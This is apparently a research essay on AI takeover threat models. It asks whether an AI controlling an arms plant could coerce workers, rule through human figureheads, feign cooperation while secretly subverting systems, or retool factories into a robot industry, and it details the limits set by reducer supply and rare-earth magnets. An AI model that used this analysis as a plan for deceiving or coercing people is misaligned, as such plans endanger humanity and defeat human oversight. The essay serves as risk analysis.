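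Byrnes's AI also has decades to work and no living enemies, advantages that an AI seizing a plant today would lack. His thought experiment is good evidence that an AI need not depend on people forever, but it is little evidence about a plant that has to be useful within months. The critic still thinks AIs could take over in the long run, and expects a successful AI to wait, like the patient one Lifland describes, until machines have replaced enough human work that people no longer matter.

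## The third view: the weapons matter more than the factory

On the third view, an AI with enough weapons might not have to convert the arms plant or wait for machines to replace human workers. The people who run mines, steelworks and chip plants already know their jobs, and the AI might be able to use the weapons to make them keep working under its orders.

For this to work, the AI has to control the weapons, people have to give in to its threats, and industry has to still be able to function after the confrontation.

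### Taking a country before building the robots

Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks to human survival, describes a scenario of this kind in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. He assumes that superintelligence and nanotechnology (here, microscopic robots that copy themselves) are impossible, because he wants a story that sceptics could accept. The AI first gains power in one country with the help of people there. It then builds a large robot industry in that country and goes to war with the rest of the world.

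Turchin puts politics first because a robot industry is hard to hide, and other countries would attack it before it was finished. Until then, the AI would also depend on steady electricity and a few data centres. If it captured a government, it could hide its role by ruling through human figureheads, and it would gain the state's weapons, including any nuclear ones. Turchin doubts that anyone would put an AI directly in charge of nuclear weapons, because the forces that hold them are so cautious. In his scenario, the AI gets its weapons by controlling a state, and arms factories play no part.

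Turchin's timing looks optimistic. He guesses that the robot industry might take about a year to build, with chip plants as the main difficulty, and he thinks it would have to grow as large as the whole world economy. A country that started with a tenth of world output would have to double its industry more than three times in that year, while the isolated zones in *AI 2027* take about a year to double once. At that rate, the captured weapons might have to deter other countries for several years. He also points out that rival AIs could use the delay to take over countries of their own.

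He also mentions a simpler possibility, which is the clearest example of the third view. An AI could rule the world without robots by enslaving people instead of killing them all, and it would need a robot industry only if it wanted to get rid of them.

In a separate online discussion, one participant argued that an AI needs its own manufacturing before it makes sense to kill the people who keep its computers running. Another suggested a halfway stage, in which the AI keeps a small workforce of people chosen as unlikely to cause trouble, and forces them to maintain its hardware and build the beginnings of a new industry. This participant had told the story to fewer than ten people, who seemed to find it more believable than nanotechnology, but their reaction doesn't show whether the plan would work. If Cotra is right that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people, a small workforce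 could not yet keep them running.

### What threats can change

A bargaining model by Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, helps to separate the power that comes from weapons from the power that comes from robots. People and an AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The AI is fully productive only if people get at least a minimum share, m, which keeps workers and their institutions going. If the AI does not care about people, its output is

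- κ(1 − x) when x is at least m
- θκ(1 − x) when x is below m

Here κ is the AI's capability, and δ is the fraction of their earlier well-being that people would lose if bargaining failed. The AI's independence from people, θ, ranges from 0 (it can do nothing without them) to 1 (it does not need them). Weapons raise δ, and robots that can replace workers raise θ.

Suppose AI has made resources twice as productive in human hands, so that people need only half of them to be as well off as before. If a breakdown would not hurt them, they would refuse any smaller share. If it would halve their well-being, they would accept about 19%, according to the model's formula for human welfare. But if workers need 30% to keep working, even a much stronger AI would have to leave them that much. It would then get 70% of its maximum output, compared with 50% if it could not threaten anyone. If people stopped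 working and θ were 0.05, it would get only 5%.

With these invented numbers, the AI gains 20 percentage points from having weapons but would lose 65 if it lost the workers. Threats can be valuable to an AI that still needs people, as the third view holds, but they don't reduce that need, so the AI would still fall short of self-sufficiency.

Mohseni also finds that suppliers have no bargaining power if the AI can get the same thing from someone else. Threats would therefore work best against one of many similar steelworks. The only company able to make a certain chipmaking machine could demand much more, and destroying it would hurt the AI too.

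### Whose orders the weapons follow

An AI that controlled only an arms plant would have weapons but would need people to agree to use them. FPV drones need pilots, and an artillery shell needs a gun and a crew.

Autonomous weapons could remove this obstacle. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, argues that someone who controlled a fraction of a country's forces might be able to seize power. In the past, a few battalions have been enough when they could stop the rest of the military from intervening. That would be hard for an AI, because soldiers who would stand aside for a popular general might well fight a machine, and an AI with one factory would have few ways to stop them.

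Also, in these coups a small group of people uses AI to take power, so weapons with a single loyal operator would obey a person. The third view requires the weapons to obey the AI against that person's wishes. If an AI did have that control over a modern military, it would already have far more weapons than one plant could make in months. The plant would mainly be useful for replacing losses in a long war.

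### Whether people would give in

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems able to bind themselves to a course of action could make credible threats, which could make coercion with AI-controlled weapons more common. But these threats would not necessarily be more likely to succeed.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has thought at length about AI takeover, is more confident that threats could work. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he imagines an AI with weapons that could kill most of a country's citizens. The country's leaders would have to choose between near-certain destruction now and promises of good treatment that might be false. Shulman thinks such threats could hold off many countermeasures while the AI built robots, but would not be enough to take over everything. Patel objected that a government might rather lose most of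 its population than lose all power to an AI.

The weapons Shulman has in mind would put an AI on the level of a superpower. A plant that makes shells or small drones might let an AI threaten a town or a nearby power station, but the national government would be under much less pressure to give in.

He also emphasizes rewards. An AI could offer advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind, in return for workers and sites for building robots. He compares this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, where a small force with better weapons attracted local allies who wanted to overthrow the Aztecs. Those allies did most of the fighting, and the Spanish gradually subjugated them as well. The comparison supports the idea that a weak newcomer can win, but it also shows how much the newcomer needs willing partners. An AI with valuable technology could make such an offer without an arms plant.

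Any deal would be hard to keep. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that conflict between AIs and people is especially likely to involve two familiar causes of war. Each side may misjudge the other's strength, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure, and may be unable to make promises the other can trust. Mohseni shows how the second problem could arise when people can stop an AI from becoming more independent. They will do so whenever they expect the next bargain to leave them worse off than the current one, even if a binding promise would have been better for both sides.

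This is a serious problem for a plan to coerce people into building robots, because every robot would make the AI less dependent on its workers. In the example above, once θ reached one half, no bargain could leave both sides better off than they would be without each other. People who understood this would have good reason to refuse early, when the AI had one plant and still needed them badly, but frightened, divided or badly informed leaders might still give in.

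### Taking over an industry without breaking it

History offers some support for the third view here. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied industrial societies under occupation, including western Europe under Germany in the Second World War, and found that ruthless invaders could compel them to collaborate. He estimated, conservatively in his view, that a conquered country was worth half as much economically as a committed ally. The usual view had been that strikes, sabotage and deliberately slow work would leave an occupier with little to take.

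In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, Brooks (1999) gives several reasons for doubt. Liberman could only study places that had already been conquered, and people who barely resist an invasion may also be easier to exploit afterwards. Britain, which Germany failed to invade, might have been much harder to run than France. Brooks also thinks the Soviet empire in eastern Europe is a bad example of profitable conquest. As late as 1988, a report put the Soviet Union's subsidies to its allies there at $17 billion a year.

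More importantly for an AI, Liberman set aside the cost of the fighting and how other countries responded. As Brooks notes, Liberman accepts that conquest is usually unprofitable once these are included. The occupiers also had large armies and home economies outside the occupied territory, whereas an AI with one arms plant would have neither.

Modern production is probably harder to seize as well. Brooks argues that conquerors gain less from the most advanced economies because companies have spread their work across more countries, rely more on alliances with other firms, and depend more on knowledge. An AI that forced one country's chip plants to stay open could still lose the foreign suppliers of their machines and chemicals. It might threaten those suppliers too, but it would then need to frighten several governments at once.

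Shulman expects AI to be far better than human occupiers at watching people, which could make open rebellion almost impossible. But surveillance would not restart trade with countries that had cut it off. It might also do little to get an engineer to volunteer the fix for a problem nobody else had noticed.

Physical damage would be worse. A commenter on Turchin's scenario gave the example of Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, which starts a nuclear war while it has only a few drones and so destroys most of the chip production it needs to build more. Weapons may be useful to an AI as a threat, but if it had to use them widely, it could lose the industry it wanted to control.

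### Asking may work better than threatening

An AI that people trusted could avoid most of these problems. According to *One does not simply replace the humans*, even a secretly hostile AI would benefit from human cooperation, because the supply chain for mass-producing robots is so long. Such an AI could pretend to be on people's side while they built that supply chain.

Shulman thinks it is easier for AIs to subvert people's computer systems secretly and wait. People who don't know about the subversion will keep building chip plants, robots and eventually an automated military, and the takeover may consist of that military ignoring an order. He describes threats and deals as options for AIs that have to act earlier, perhaps because they face replacement, as in Lifland's example, or because they might be caught if they waited.

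Another of Turchin's commenters thought that even secrecy might be unnecessary. Companies would trade with a growing robot sector and do the jobs its machines could not yet do. The sector could eventually outbid everyone else for land, security and political influence, until it pushed people aside as a powerful landlord might.

Seizing an arms plant would put this cooperation at risk for a fairly small stock of weapons. That could still be a reasonable gamble for an AI that had already lost people's trust, since it would have little cooperation left to lose.

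### Which factory would be the better prize?

Other factories look more useful if the aim is to build an industry.

| Factory | What it adds to a robot industry | What it adds to coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Robot factory | Machines that may already replace some human work, with designs and suppliers for more | Little at first |
| Machine-tool maker | Equipment for making many other machines, including more machine tools | Little at first |
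| Car plant | Assembly on a huge scale and a large network of suppliers | Little until it changes products |
| Arms plant | Metalworking or electronics assembly, depending on the plant | Weapons and a way to replace them |

A robot factory would help most directly, because its robots could raise θ straight away if they were good enough to do useful work. A machine-tool maker would take longer to help, since somebody still has to build robots with its tools, but those tools can be used in every later stage of growth, including the maker's own expansion. Car plants are further from producing robots, but there are many of them and they are very large.

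Each of these would stop if its suppliers refused to deal with the AI. But an AI could buy or rent any of them through an ordinary company, which would alarm people less than a change of control at a munitions factory.

Only the arms plant offers weapons immediately, but that advantage might not last. Shulman expects that a large robot industry could produce military equipment quickly, and car makers have switched to making planes and tanks before. An AI with a robot industry could get weapons more easily than an AI with weapons could get a robot industry. If it already had a robot factory and expected an attack, it might want an arms plant to help protect the factory, so an arms plant makes more sense as a second acquisition than as a first.

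## Can the machines in an arms plant make other things?

An arms plant could start an industry only if its machines can make something besides arms. Kidron doubted that much of this equipment had any other use, while people who hold the first view assume that a lathe can cut a robot's shaft as easily as a shell. Both are right about some of the machines, which differ mainly in what fixes the shape of the product. On a modern lathe, it is a computer program that an operator can replace in minutes, while a mould is a block of steel with the shape cut into it.

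### From lathes to filling lines

| Equipment | What it takes to redirect it | Use in making a robot | Use in making a machine tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | New programs, cutters and fixtures | Shafts, joint housings, brackets, gear blanks | Spindles, screws, small slides, spare parts |
| 3D printers | A new design file, sometimes a new material | Covers, brackets, simple grippers | Guards, and patterns for castings |
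| Electronics assembly lines | New programs, stencils and tests | Motor-control boards, wiring | Control boards, wiring |
| Forging presses | New dies | Rough blanks for large joints | Rough blanks for spindles and gears |
| Explosive-filling lines | Cleaning and rebuilding | Conveyors, pumps, perhaps some robot arms | The same |
| Moulds, dies and fixtures | Usually replacement | Very little | Very little |

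Machine tools would be the most valuable equipment, but a shell factory lacks a balanced set of them. Its lathes suit round objects about 155 mm across. A robot also has many flat or irregular parts, which need milling machines. If the lathes were built to repeat a few cuts very quickly, even a different round part might be awkward to make on them.

A machine tool is harder to make than a robot's frame. It needs a heavy, stiff bed with very straight slides, because any error in the bed reappears in everything the machine cuts. Someone has to cast the bed in a foundry and then machine it on an even larger machine. Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors, did such work during the Second World War. In about 1941, the American government asked it to build 100 enormous planers (machines that cut long flat surfaces) because their usual maker could not keep up. But Fisher Body already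 had many of the skills, because it had made its own dies and special tools for more than 30 years.

An electronics line places small components on circuit boards and solders them. With new programs, it could make boards that control a robot's motors, as long as chips kept arriving. However, many drone plants have only wiring benches, which are easy to switch to other products but don't make parts.

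A forging press can form many shapes if someone makes new dies, the hard steel blocks that shape the metal. Scranton's presses make tubes, so their closest product for a robot industry is probably the hydraulic cylinder, which moves the arm of an excavator, although the inside of a cylinder needs a much smoother finish than the inside of a shell. A shell factory might therefore be better at making parts for mining and construction machines than for humanoid robots.

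Filling lines are the least useful for making other things. They contain tanks, pipes and pouring equipment in buildings designed to limit the damage from an accident. Cutting or welding anything that still has explosive on it would be dangerous. An AI that took over BAE's automated plant at Glascoed could move the driverless vehicles and some of the robots elsewhere, but it would have little use for the rest.

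### What buyers paid for the machines in closed plants

Sales of used equipment offer a check on this sorting. When the Cold War ended, American military spending on aerospace equipment fell back to its 1977 level. In *Displaced Capital*, Ramey and Shapiro (2001) followed the equipment from three large plants in southern California that were shutting down. The plants had made missiles and military or commercial aircraft, and they sold over 20,000 lots, from milling machines to cafeteria chairs, for $18.7 million.

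Other aerospace companies bought 24% of the equipment by value, about 30 times the industry's share of all American equipment spending. Metal and machinery firms bought 28%. Another 23% went to dealers, who may have sold some of it back to aerospace companies. So the machines were worth most to the industry they came from, but many other manufacturers wanted them too.

For 127 of the more expensive items, all from one plant, Ramey and Shapiro also knew the original cost. They separated the loss of value from ageing from the loss that came with selling the item at all. Leaving out two small terms, their formula is

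price = (1 − d) × R × e^(−(0.09a − 0.0013a²))

R is the original cost adjusted for inflation, a is the item's age in years, and d is the discount for that type of equipment. The discount was 63% for machine tools and measuring instruments, 42% for forklifts, and 84% for profilers, giant cutting machines that shape sections of wing and fuselage. A $100,000 machine tool would fetch about $38,000 if resold immediately and less than $20,000 after ten years. Overall, the items sold for 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost, after allowing for their age.

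The profilers did so badly because few other industries cut such large pieces of metal. The machines were at least 75 feet long, and Ramey and Shapiro mention a newspaper report of one that cost $5 million new and sold for $2,500. They also describe a wind tunnel that could produce winds of 270 miles per hour. Its new owner rented it for $900 an hour to customers such as architects and bicycle helmet designers, most of whom needed only gentle winds, not the high speeds that were the tunnel's most expensive feature.

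Price is only a rough guide to a machine's usefulness, partly because a buyer pays for what the machine adds to the equipment they already own or could buy elsewhere. An AI with one plant would have few alternatives. It might even want a profiler, if the machine was stiff enough to cut the long iron beds of new machine tools.

The circumstances of the sales probably lowered prices too. So many aerospace plants were closing that other aerospace firms, the most natural buyers, had little need for more equipment. One owner with plenty of cash spent four months finding private buyers before holding an auction, and 32% of its sales went to aerospace firms. Another, which was deep in debt, went straight to auction, and less than 5% of its sales went to aerospace firms, although its equipment seems to have been similar. Buyers also had to pay for transport and installation, which an AI using the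 machines where they stood would avoid. So the 28 cents probably understates how useful the machines would be to a new owner in the same building.

On the other hand, buyers at the sales could choose only the machines they needed from thousands of lots. A metal shop could buy one more lathe without taking the profiler. An AI would have to build a robot with the machines in the collection, even if some that it needed were missing. Forklifts kept their value best because almost every business can use one, but they can't make anything.

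The process was slow. At the plant Ramey and Shapiro knew most about, output and employment fell by about 75% over four years before the company decided to close it, and the sales began 13 months after that decision. Another plant held auctions over a year and a half. Most of this time was spent finishing old orders and finding buyers, so these delays don't show how long a determined new owner would need. Ramey and Shapiro guess that many machines were working again within a few months of being sold.

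Kermani and Ma's later paper, *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, covers more industries, using estimates from about 400 American bankruptcies between 2000 and 2018. Companies reorganising under bankruptcy law have to report what their assets would fetch if they closed, and specialist appraisers usually help with the estimates. In the average industry, property, plant and equipment would fetch 35% of its book value. The figure was 39% for makers of metal products, 36% for machinery, 35% for electronic equipment and 24% for chemicals. An earlier version, *Asset Specificity of Non-Financial Firms* (2020), gives 32% for aerospace equipment, close to Ramey and Shapiro's 28%.

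The low figure for chemicals fits the poor prospects of an explosives plant. When Lyondell Chemical went bankrupt, its plants and equipment had a book value of $9.4 billion but an estimated sale value of $1.6 billion. The evidence about steel is less consistent. An auctioneer told Ramey and Shapiro that aerospace equipment rated 10 out of 10 for resale to other industries and steel equipment rated 2. Yet Kermani and Ma estimate 43% for producers of basic metals and 38% for makers of transport equipment. Kermani and Ma's figures include buildings as well as machines, which may partly explain the difference.

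Kermani and Ma found that equipment loses more value when it is expensive to move, wears out quickly or was designed for a particular customer. These three factors explain nearly 40% of the variation in that loss between industries. Their estimates imply that equipment with none of these drawbacks would recover about 100% of its value. An AI that left the machines where they were would not have to pay to move them, so the main obstacle would be custom design, which would limit the forging dies much more than the lathes.

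### Turning car plants into arms plants, and back

A factory loses its programs, layouts and experienced staff when its machines are auctioned separately. Whole factories that changed products are therefore a better test, and the largest example is the American car industry in the 1940s.

People disagreed at the time about how much of the car industry's plant could be adapted. In a radio speech in December 1940, the union leader Walter Reuther argued that car plants used only half their capacity over a year and that the other half could make aircraft (Reuther (1940), in *Speeches; Aircraft Production*). According to Wanek (2026), in *Arsenal in Transition*, early estimates ranged from 15% to 50%, with the car companies' own figures near the bottom. The companies had a reason to be pessimistic, since car sales were booming. A Senate committee noted that they changed their position only after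 the government made it impossible to keep building cars.

But the companies were partly right. In October 1941, they planned to do 62% of their defence work in new government-funded factories and 38% in converted ones. Thorpe's *US automobile conversion for war production, 1944, 1950* lists the plants that did aircraft work in 1944, and many of those run by car companies were new buildings.

How well a plant converted depended on how closely the new product resembled the old one. Wanek explains that companies made most military trucks and jeeps in converted plants, but tanks needed a different factory layout and many more machine tools. Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to make aircraft engines. Munitions needed entirely new plants because so few civilian factories had suitable equipment. Some munitions machines were therefore probably too specialised to be much use in ordinary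 factories, though Wanek does not consider conversion in that direction.

Small firms sometimes switched to very different products. *Converting Industry*, a wartime appeal on behalf of small manufacturers, describes a plant that went from orange squeezers to gauges and another that went from hair curlers to aircraft clamps. Thorpe's list includes a piano company that built gliders. Most of these firms made a fairly simple item or one part of a larger product, and another company did the final assembly elsewhere. The examples in *Converting Industry* were chosen to persuade the government that small firms deserved contracts, so they don't show how many firms failed to convert.

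The American car industry switched to defence work quickly, but only after more than a year of planning, building and ordering tools. The government stopped production of passenger cars after the January 1942 quotas, and by July about 95% of the industry was working on defence. The country had built only 35 tanks between 1920 and 1935. By the end of the war, plants run by car companies had made more than 47,000, over half of the American total.

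The car companies' switch from weapons back to cars looks like the change to civilian machines that an AI would want. Before the war in Europe ended, Time's *autos nine months or two* reported that the companies expected to need up to nine months after victory there to produce their first cars, while a senior official predicted three months. The companies may have exaggerated, because they were bargaining for priority in buying new machine tools.

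The car companies also asked for freedom to move government-owned tools and materials out of their plants. So much of the work of reconversion was clearing out wartime equipment and putting the car lines back, and very little was adapting tank machinery to make cars. The companies knew how to make their old product, had customers waiting for it and still had many of the people who used to build it. A factory that had only ever made shells would have no old line to restore. The history of reconversion is therefore much better evidence about how flexible car companies are than about how flexible arms machinery is.

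### Suppliers that serve both markets

After the Cold War, many people expected defence factories to have trouble finding civilian work. The Office of Technology Assessment (1994), which advised the US Congress, wrote that the defence industry had become largely isolated from the rest of manufacturing. According to MIT News, the usual view was that conversion would be "costly and have little chance for success". The three plants in California seem to fit this view, since their owners closed them and accepted a fraction of what the machinery had cost.

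By contrast, four in five suppliers that did defence work sold most of their output to civilian customers, according to *Are Defense and Non-Defense Manufacturing Practices All That Different?* (Kelley and Watkins, 1998). The paper reports a 1991 survey of 973 American plants in 21 industries that do a lot of metal cutting. About half did some defence work, either directly or for larger contractors, and the typical plant in that half sold only 15% of its output for defence.

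Visits to several plants suggested that they used the same workers and equipment for military and civilian products. Electroid made brakes and clutches for industrial robots, packaging machines, Apache helicopters and the turret of the M1 tank. A worker could spend an hour on a military part and the next hour on one for an industrial machine. The company put parts for military, aerospace and nuclear customers in blue bins and all other parts in tan ones, mainly to remind workers that the parts in blue bins had stricter instructions. Delroyd Worm Gear made large speed-reducing gears for conveyors, printing presses and navy ships, and set aside no machines or workers for the navy.

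Defence suppliers were also more likely to have flexible equipment. In Kelley and Watkins's survey, 66% of plants with defence contracts had programmable machine tools, compared with 50% of the others. A later paper from the same survey, *Manufacturing scale, lot sizes and product complexity in defense and commercial manufacturing* (Watkins and Kelley, 2001), found that the two groups did not differ on average in how many parts they machined or in batch size.

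This is the best evidence that the machines that make weapons can make other things, but most of it concerns plants that already did so. The survey left out tanks, ships and electronics. About a third of the military goods by value came from plants that sold at least 80% of their output for defence, and a shell factory like Scranton presumably belongs in that group. Large contractors mostly assembled parts from suppliers, so their own plants had less general-purpose machinery than you might expect from their products.

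Kelley and Watkins cite a government study of small Californian firms that supplied military aircraft programmes. Between 1992 and 1995, 94% of these firms stayed in business while large plants nearby were closing.

The thousands of small suppliers to the arms industry would be its most adaptable part for an AI, but they hardly count as arms plants. One of them, the brake maker Electroid, was already making parts for robots. But a brake maker has no weapons to offer, and an AI with money could order parts from one.

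### How long would retooling take?

Europe's current factory conversions also go from cars to arms. In September 2026, Volkswagen agreed terms for a possible sale of its plant in Osnabrück, Germany, to the state of Lower Saxony and the investment firm Aurelius. Evertiq's *Volkswagen's Osnabrück plant to be converted into defence manufacturing hub* (2026) reports that car production will end in summer 2027 and that the plant will move to defence work gradually. The first project is to make air-defence systems with Rafael, the Israeli company behind Iron Dome, according to The Munich Eye's *Volkswagen Sells Osnabrück Plant for Defense Industry Conversion*. The plan shows that investors and a government see value in an old car plant's site and workforce. Nobody will know for some time how many of its machines will be useful for defence work.

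War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that converting factories between civilian and military production has become much harder since the 1940s. A wartime bomber and a Ford car both needed stamping, riveting, welding and piston engines, whereas an F-35 fighter and a Ford pickup have far less in common. This argument is strong for fighters and advanced missiles but matters less for simpler products such as shells and cheap drones.

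Epoch AI estimates that fully retooling an American car assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months. Its example is Ford's plant in Louisville, which it says took 8 to 10 months to switch from petrol to electric vehicles. Building a new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries, so retooling saves a lot of time there. It saves little in China, where companies can build a factory in 6 to 9 months if they hurry, though 10 to 12 months is more usual.

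In those months, a rich company with willing suppliers and its own experienced engineers switched from one kind of car to another. Arms plants could be faster or slower. A drone plant that received complete kits of parts could probably start assembling simple wheeled robots within weeks, since the main changes would be to the benches, instructions and tests. A shell works would need milling machines, new dies and somewhere to assemble its products. If the AI had to order the machines, the wait could be long. Wanek reports that buyers in the Second World War waited 6 to 12 months for machine tools, because many buyers were suddenly ordering from a small industry.

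A very capable AI could speed up the design work, but that may be the smaller part of the job. Ford had to make 372 changes to the first design of the B-24 bomber, which took 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. Later changes to a gun turret in the nose took another 53,000 hours of engineering and 208,000 of retooling. Engineering was about a sixth of the total, so even if an AI had done all of it instantly, people would still have had to do the other five sixths. Programmable machines have probably reduced the hands-on share since then, and in the *AI 2027* scenario, superintelligent AIs also make each worker faster. But someone or something still has to install the fixtures, try out the dies and correct the first bad parts.

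Preparation helps more. Before the war, the American government gave some companies small trial contracts so that they could learn to make military goods. Winchester estimated that its trial contract let it start full production of the M1 rifle a year earlier. An AI that people trusted might arrange something similar by persuading an arms company to buy flexible machines and make a few robots. Flexible machines don't cost much more than ordinary ones. Managers at a car plant that Ramey and Shapiro visited said they had paid an extra 10 or 15% for machine tools that were easy to reconfigure.

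American policy may create more factories of this kind. The House Appropriations Committee has proposed a Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network, a group of civilian companies that would be ready to switch to defence production. Wanek supports the idea but considers the proposed $131 million far too little. Like the factories SCSP proposed, the network's factories would be easier to convert to making robots than a traditional munitions plant.

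A plant that is retooling also makes fewer weapons. Ford dealt with changes to the B-24 by building the old version in batches while it prepared the line for the next one. An AI could likewise keep some machines making shells while it converted others, but it would get its robots later. If it expected an attack within the year, it might have to keep most of the plant making weapons.

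## Which parts and materials would have to come from outside?

Even if a weapons factory's lathes could cut shafts for robots, the factory would still need steel for the shafts and motors to turn them. An AI that controlled the factory might therefore run out of parts and materials long before it reached the limits of what the machines could make. How soon that happened would depend on how much a robot has in common with the factory's old product, and on who would supply the parts and materials that differ.

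### What a small drone shares with a humanoid robot

The biggest difference between the parts of a humanoid robot and those of a small attack drone is the reducer, a precision gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong motion a joint needs. Epoch AI counts 20 to 40 reducers in a typical humanoid, in major joints such as the hips and knees. A small attack drone has none, because its motors turn the propellers directly. The table compares the other parts, starting from the drone diagram in the Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal* and Epoch AI's list of robot components.

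| Part | Small attack drone | Humanoid robot | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | Carbon-fibre arms and plates | Metal and plastic limbs | Some materials |
| Propellers | Four | None | No |
| Motors | Four, built for speed | Dozens, built for precise control | Magnets, copper and bearings, but rarely the motors |
| Reducers | None | 20 to 40 | No |
| Screws that turn rotation into a push | None | In some limbs | No |
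| Joint-angle and torque sensors | None | At the joints | No |
| Motion sensors | On the flight controller | In the body, for balance | Yes |
| Cameras | One, sometimes thermal | Several, mostly ordinary | Often |
| Control boards | Flight controller, speed controller | Main computer, many motor controllers | Many chips, but not the boards |
| Battery | Small lithium pack | Larger lithium pack | Similar cells |

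Drones and humanoids overlap most in how they sense, compute and store energy, and least in how they move.

Epoch AI also estimated how many humanoids the world could build each year if every supplier of a part sold only to robot makers. Reducers would limit production most. Supplies of cameras, motion sensors, bearings, batteries and wiring would set no practical limit. For example, companies make about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them.

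| Type of reducer | World output a year | Number in each humanoid | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary (thighs and other load-bearing joints) | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal (elbows) | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave (wrists and other tight spaces) | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

There would be enough torque sensors for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and enough high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's angle, for the same number. Planetary roller screws, which push a limb in or out, would be enough for 1.5 million. A small drone has none of these parts either. Epoch AI expects drone makers to run short of propellers first, and possibly chips, but factories can expand propeller output much more easily than reducer output. So a drone plant already buys and fits much of what a robot needs, but not the parts that robot makers would run short of first.

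Reducers are not scarce yet. Manufacturers built only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, a thirtieth of what reducer output would allow. Epoch AI expects that output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and thinks a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Chinese firms are already investing heavily and accepting low margins. Total reducer supply matters most for a worldwide robot boom, and would matter less to an AI with one plant than whether anyone would sell to it.

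The table may also understate what part of the drone industry could contribute. A company that makes drone motors already winds coils, fits magnets and balances spinning parts, and a robot joint is roughly a motor plus a reducer, a sensor and a controller. A firm that sold both drone motors and finished robot joints would be far more useful to the AI than a drone plant. But most drone plants buy their motors, and a motor maker that has never cut precision gears would still lack the reducer, which is the hardest part to make.

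An AI could also build robots that need no precision reducers. The world makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year but only 17 million precision reducers, so most of those robots must be built without them. A drone plant could probably also make carts without reducers, which could move parts around a factory but couldn't pick them up.

### How far would 100,000 reducers go?

An AI with a stock of 100,000 reducers could build 5,000 robots if each needed 20, or 2,500 if each needed 40. Adding lathes or electricity, or improving the assembly line, would use up the stock sooner without increasing the total number of robots.

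The true number would probably be lower, because a wrist reducer cannot replace one in a thigh. If the AI has a stock Sᵢ of each part and a robot needs aᵢ of it, then

number of robots = the smallest of S₁/a₁, S₂/a₂, S₃/a₃ and so on.

Epoch AI's figures imply that each humanoid has 22 reducers. A stock of 100,000 reducers, with the three types in the right proportions, would be enough for about 4,500 robots. If the stock had equal numbers of each type, the strain-wave reducers would run out after 2,777 robots, with almost 39,000 of the other types left over. Keeping a fifth of that stock for repairs would cut the 2,777 to about 2,200.

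A simpler design might help more than a larger stock. A robot with a wheeled base, two six-jointed arms and simple grippers might need only 12 reducers, so the same 100,000 reducers could be enough for more than 8,000 robots. Epoch AI notes that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. It thinks elaborate hands like those on Tesla's current Optimus robot, which have roughly 50 actuators each, could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. At 66 reducers per robot, the stock would be enough for about 1,500 robots.

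An AI that could still trade might be able to buy 100,000 reducers, since that is 0.6% of a year's world output. If it openly turned against people, it would have to rely on what it had stored and what it could scavenge. Factories contain many robot arms, and companies make another 570,000 a year. A typical arm has six joints, so an AI would have to take apart about 17,000 arms to collect 100,000 reducers. It would usually do better to keep the arms intact, because they can already do factory work.

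The remaining option is to make reducers. Epoch AI says they are much easier to make than chips, because their tolerances are in micrometres instead of nanometres and they don't need clean rooms. A factory still needs gear-cutting and grinding machines, good steel, careful heat treatment and very accurate measuring equipment. A shell works has furnaces and lathes, so it is closer to being able to make reducers than a drone plant is. Delroyd, an American gear maker that supplies both the navy and civilian industry, is closer still, though its gears are much larger than a robot's. On this evidence, an AI that wanted robots should prefer a gear supplier to a drone plant.

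### What drone makers still import

A drone plant that started making robots would have the new problem of getting reducers, and it would still be short of the parts it already struggles to get. Ukraine's drone industry is the best example of these existing shortages, because its companies have had urgent reasons to replace foreign parts since 2022.

In late 2025, the Snake Island Institute estimated how much of each component in Ukrainian drones and other uncrewed systems came from Ukrainian makers:

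| Component | Ukrainian share | Main inputs that makers still imported |
|---|---|---|
| Airframes | 85% | Carbon fibre |
| Control radios | 70% | Chips and circuit boards |
| Analogue video transmitters | 55% | Chips and circuit boards |
| Flight and speed controllers | 25% | Chips and circuit boards |
| Thermal cameras | 14% | Sensors and lenses |
| Motors | 12% | Magnets and bearings |

These figures are rough because they rest on what manufacturers said about their own output and the size of the market. They are also about a year old, and the institute thought Ukrainian makers could reach 50% of motors and 90% of thermal cameras within a year. But Ukrainian firms have clearly done best with the simplest parts.

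Components made in Ukraine can still depend on Chinese supplies. Ukrainian motor makers use local copper wire and get up to about 80% of their stators (the fixed part of the motor) in Ukraine, but their magnets, bearings and milling cutters come almost entirely from China. Battery firms assemble packs in Ukraine from imported cells. Companies solder chips onto boards in Ukraine, but often order the more complex boards from Chinese factories.

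Magnets are especially important because robots need them too. *The Drone Supply Chain War*, by the American think tank CSIS, estimates that each small drone motor contains 5 to 15 grams of rare-earth magnet, so a drone with four motors needs 20 to 60 grams. Ukraine was making about 200,000 FPV drones a month in 2025, which would take 4 to 12 tonnes of magnets a month. That is less than one truckload, but China makes about 90% of the world's supply of these magnets. Mining the metals elsewhere would not end the dependence on China if Chinese factories still had to turn them into magnets.

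CSIS finds a similar pattern in batteries, where China refines about two thirds of the world's lithium and makes more than 70% of the graphite material for one of the electrodes. It thinks even a modest export control could disrupt drone assembly within weeks. A humanoid has many more motors than a drone and a much larger battery, so an AI that switched from drones to humanoids would need more of these materials for each machine.

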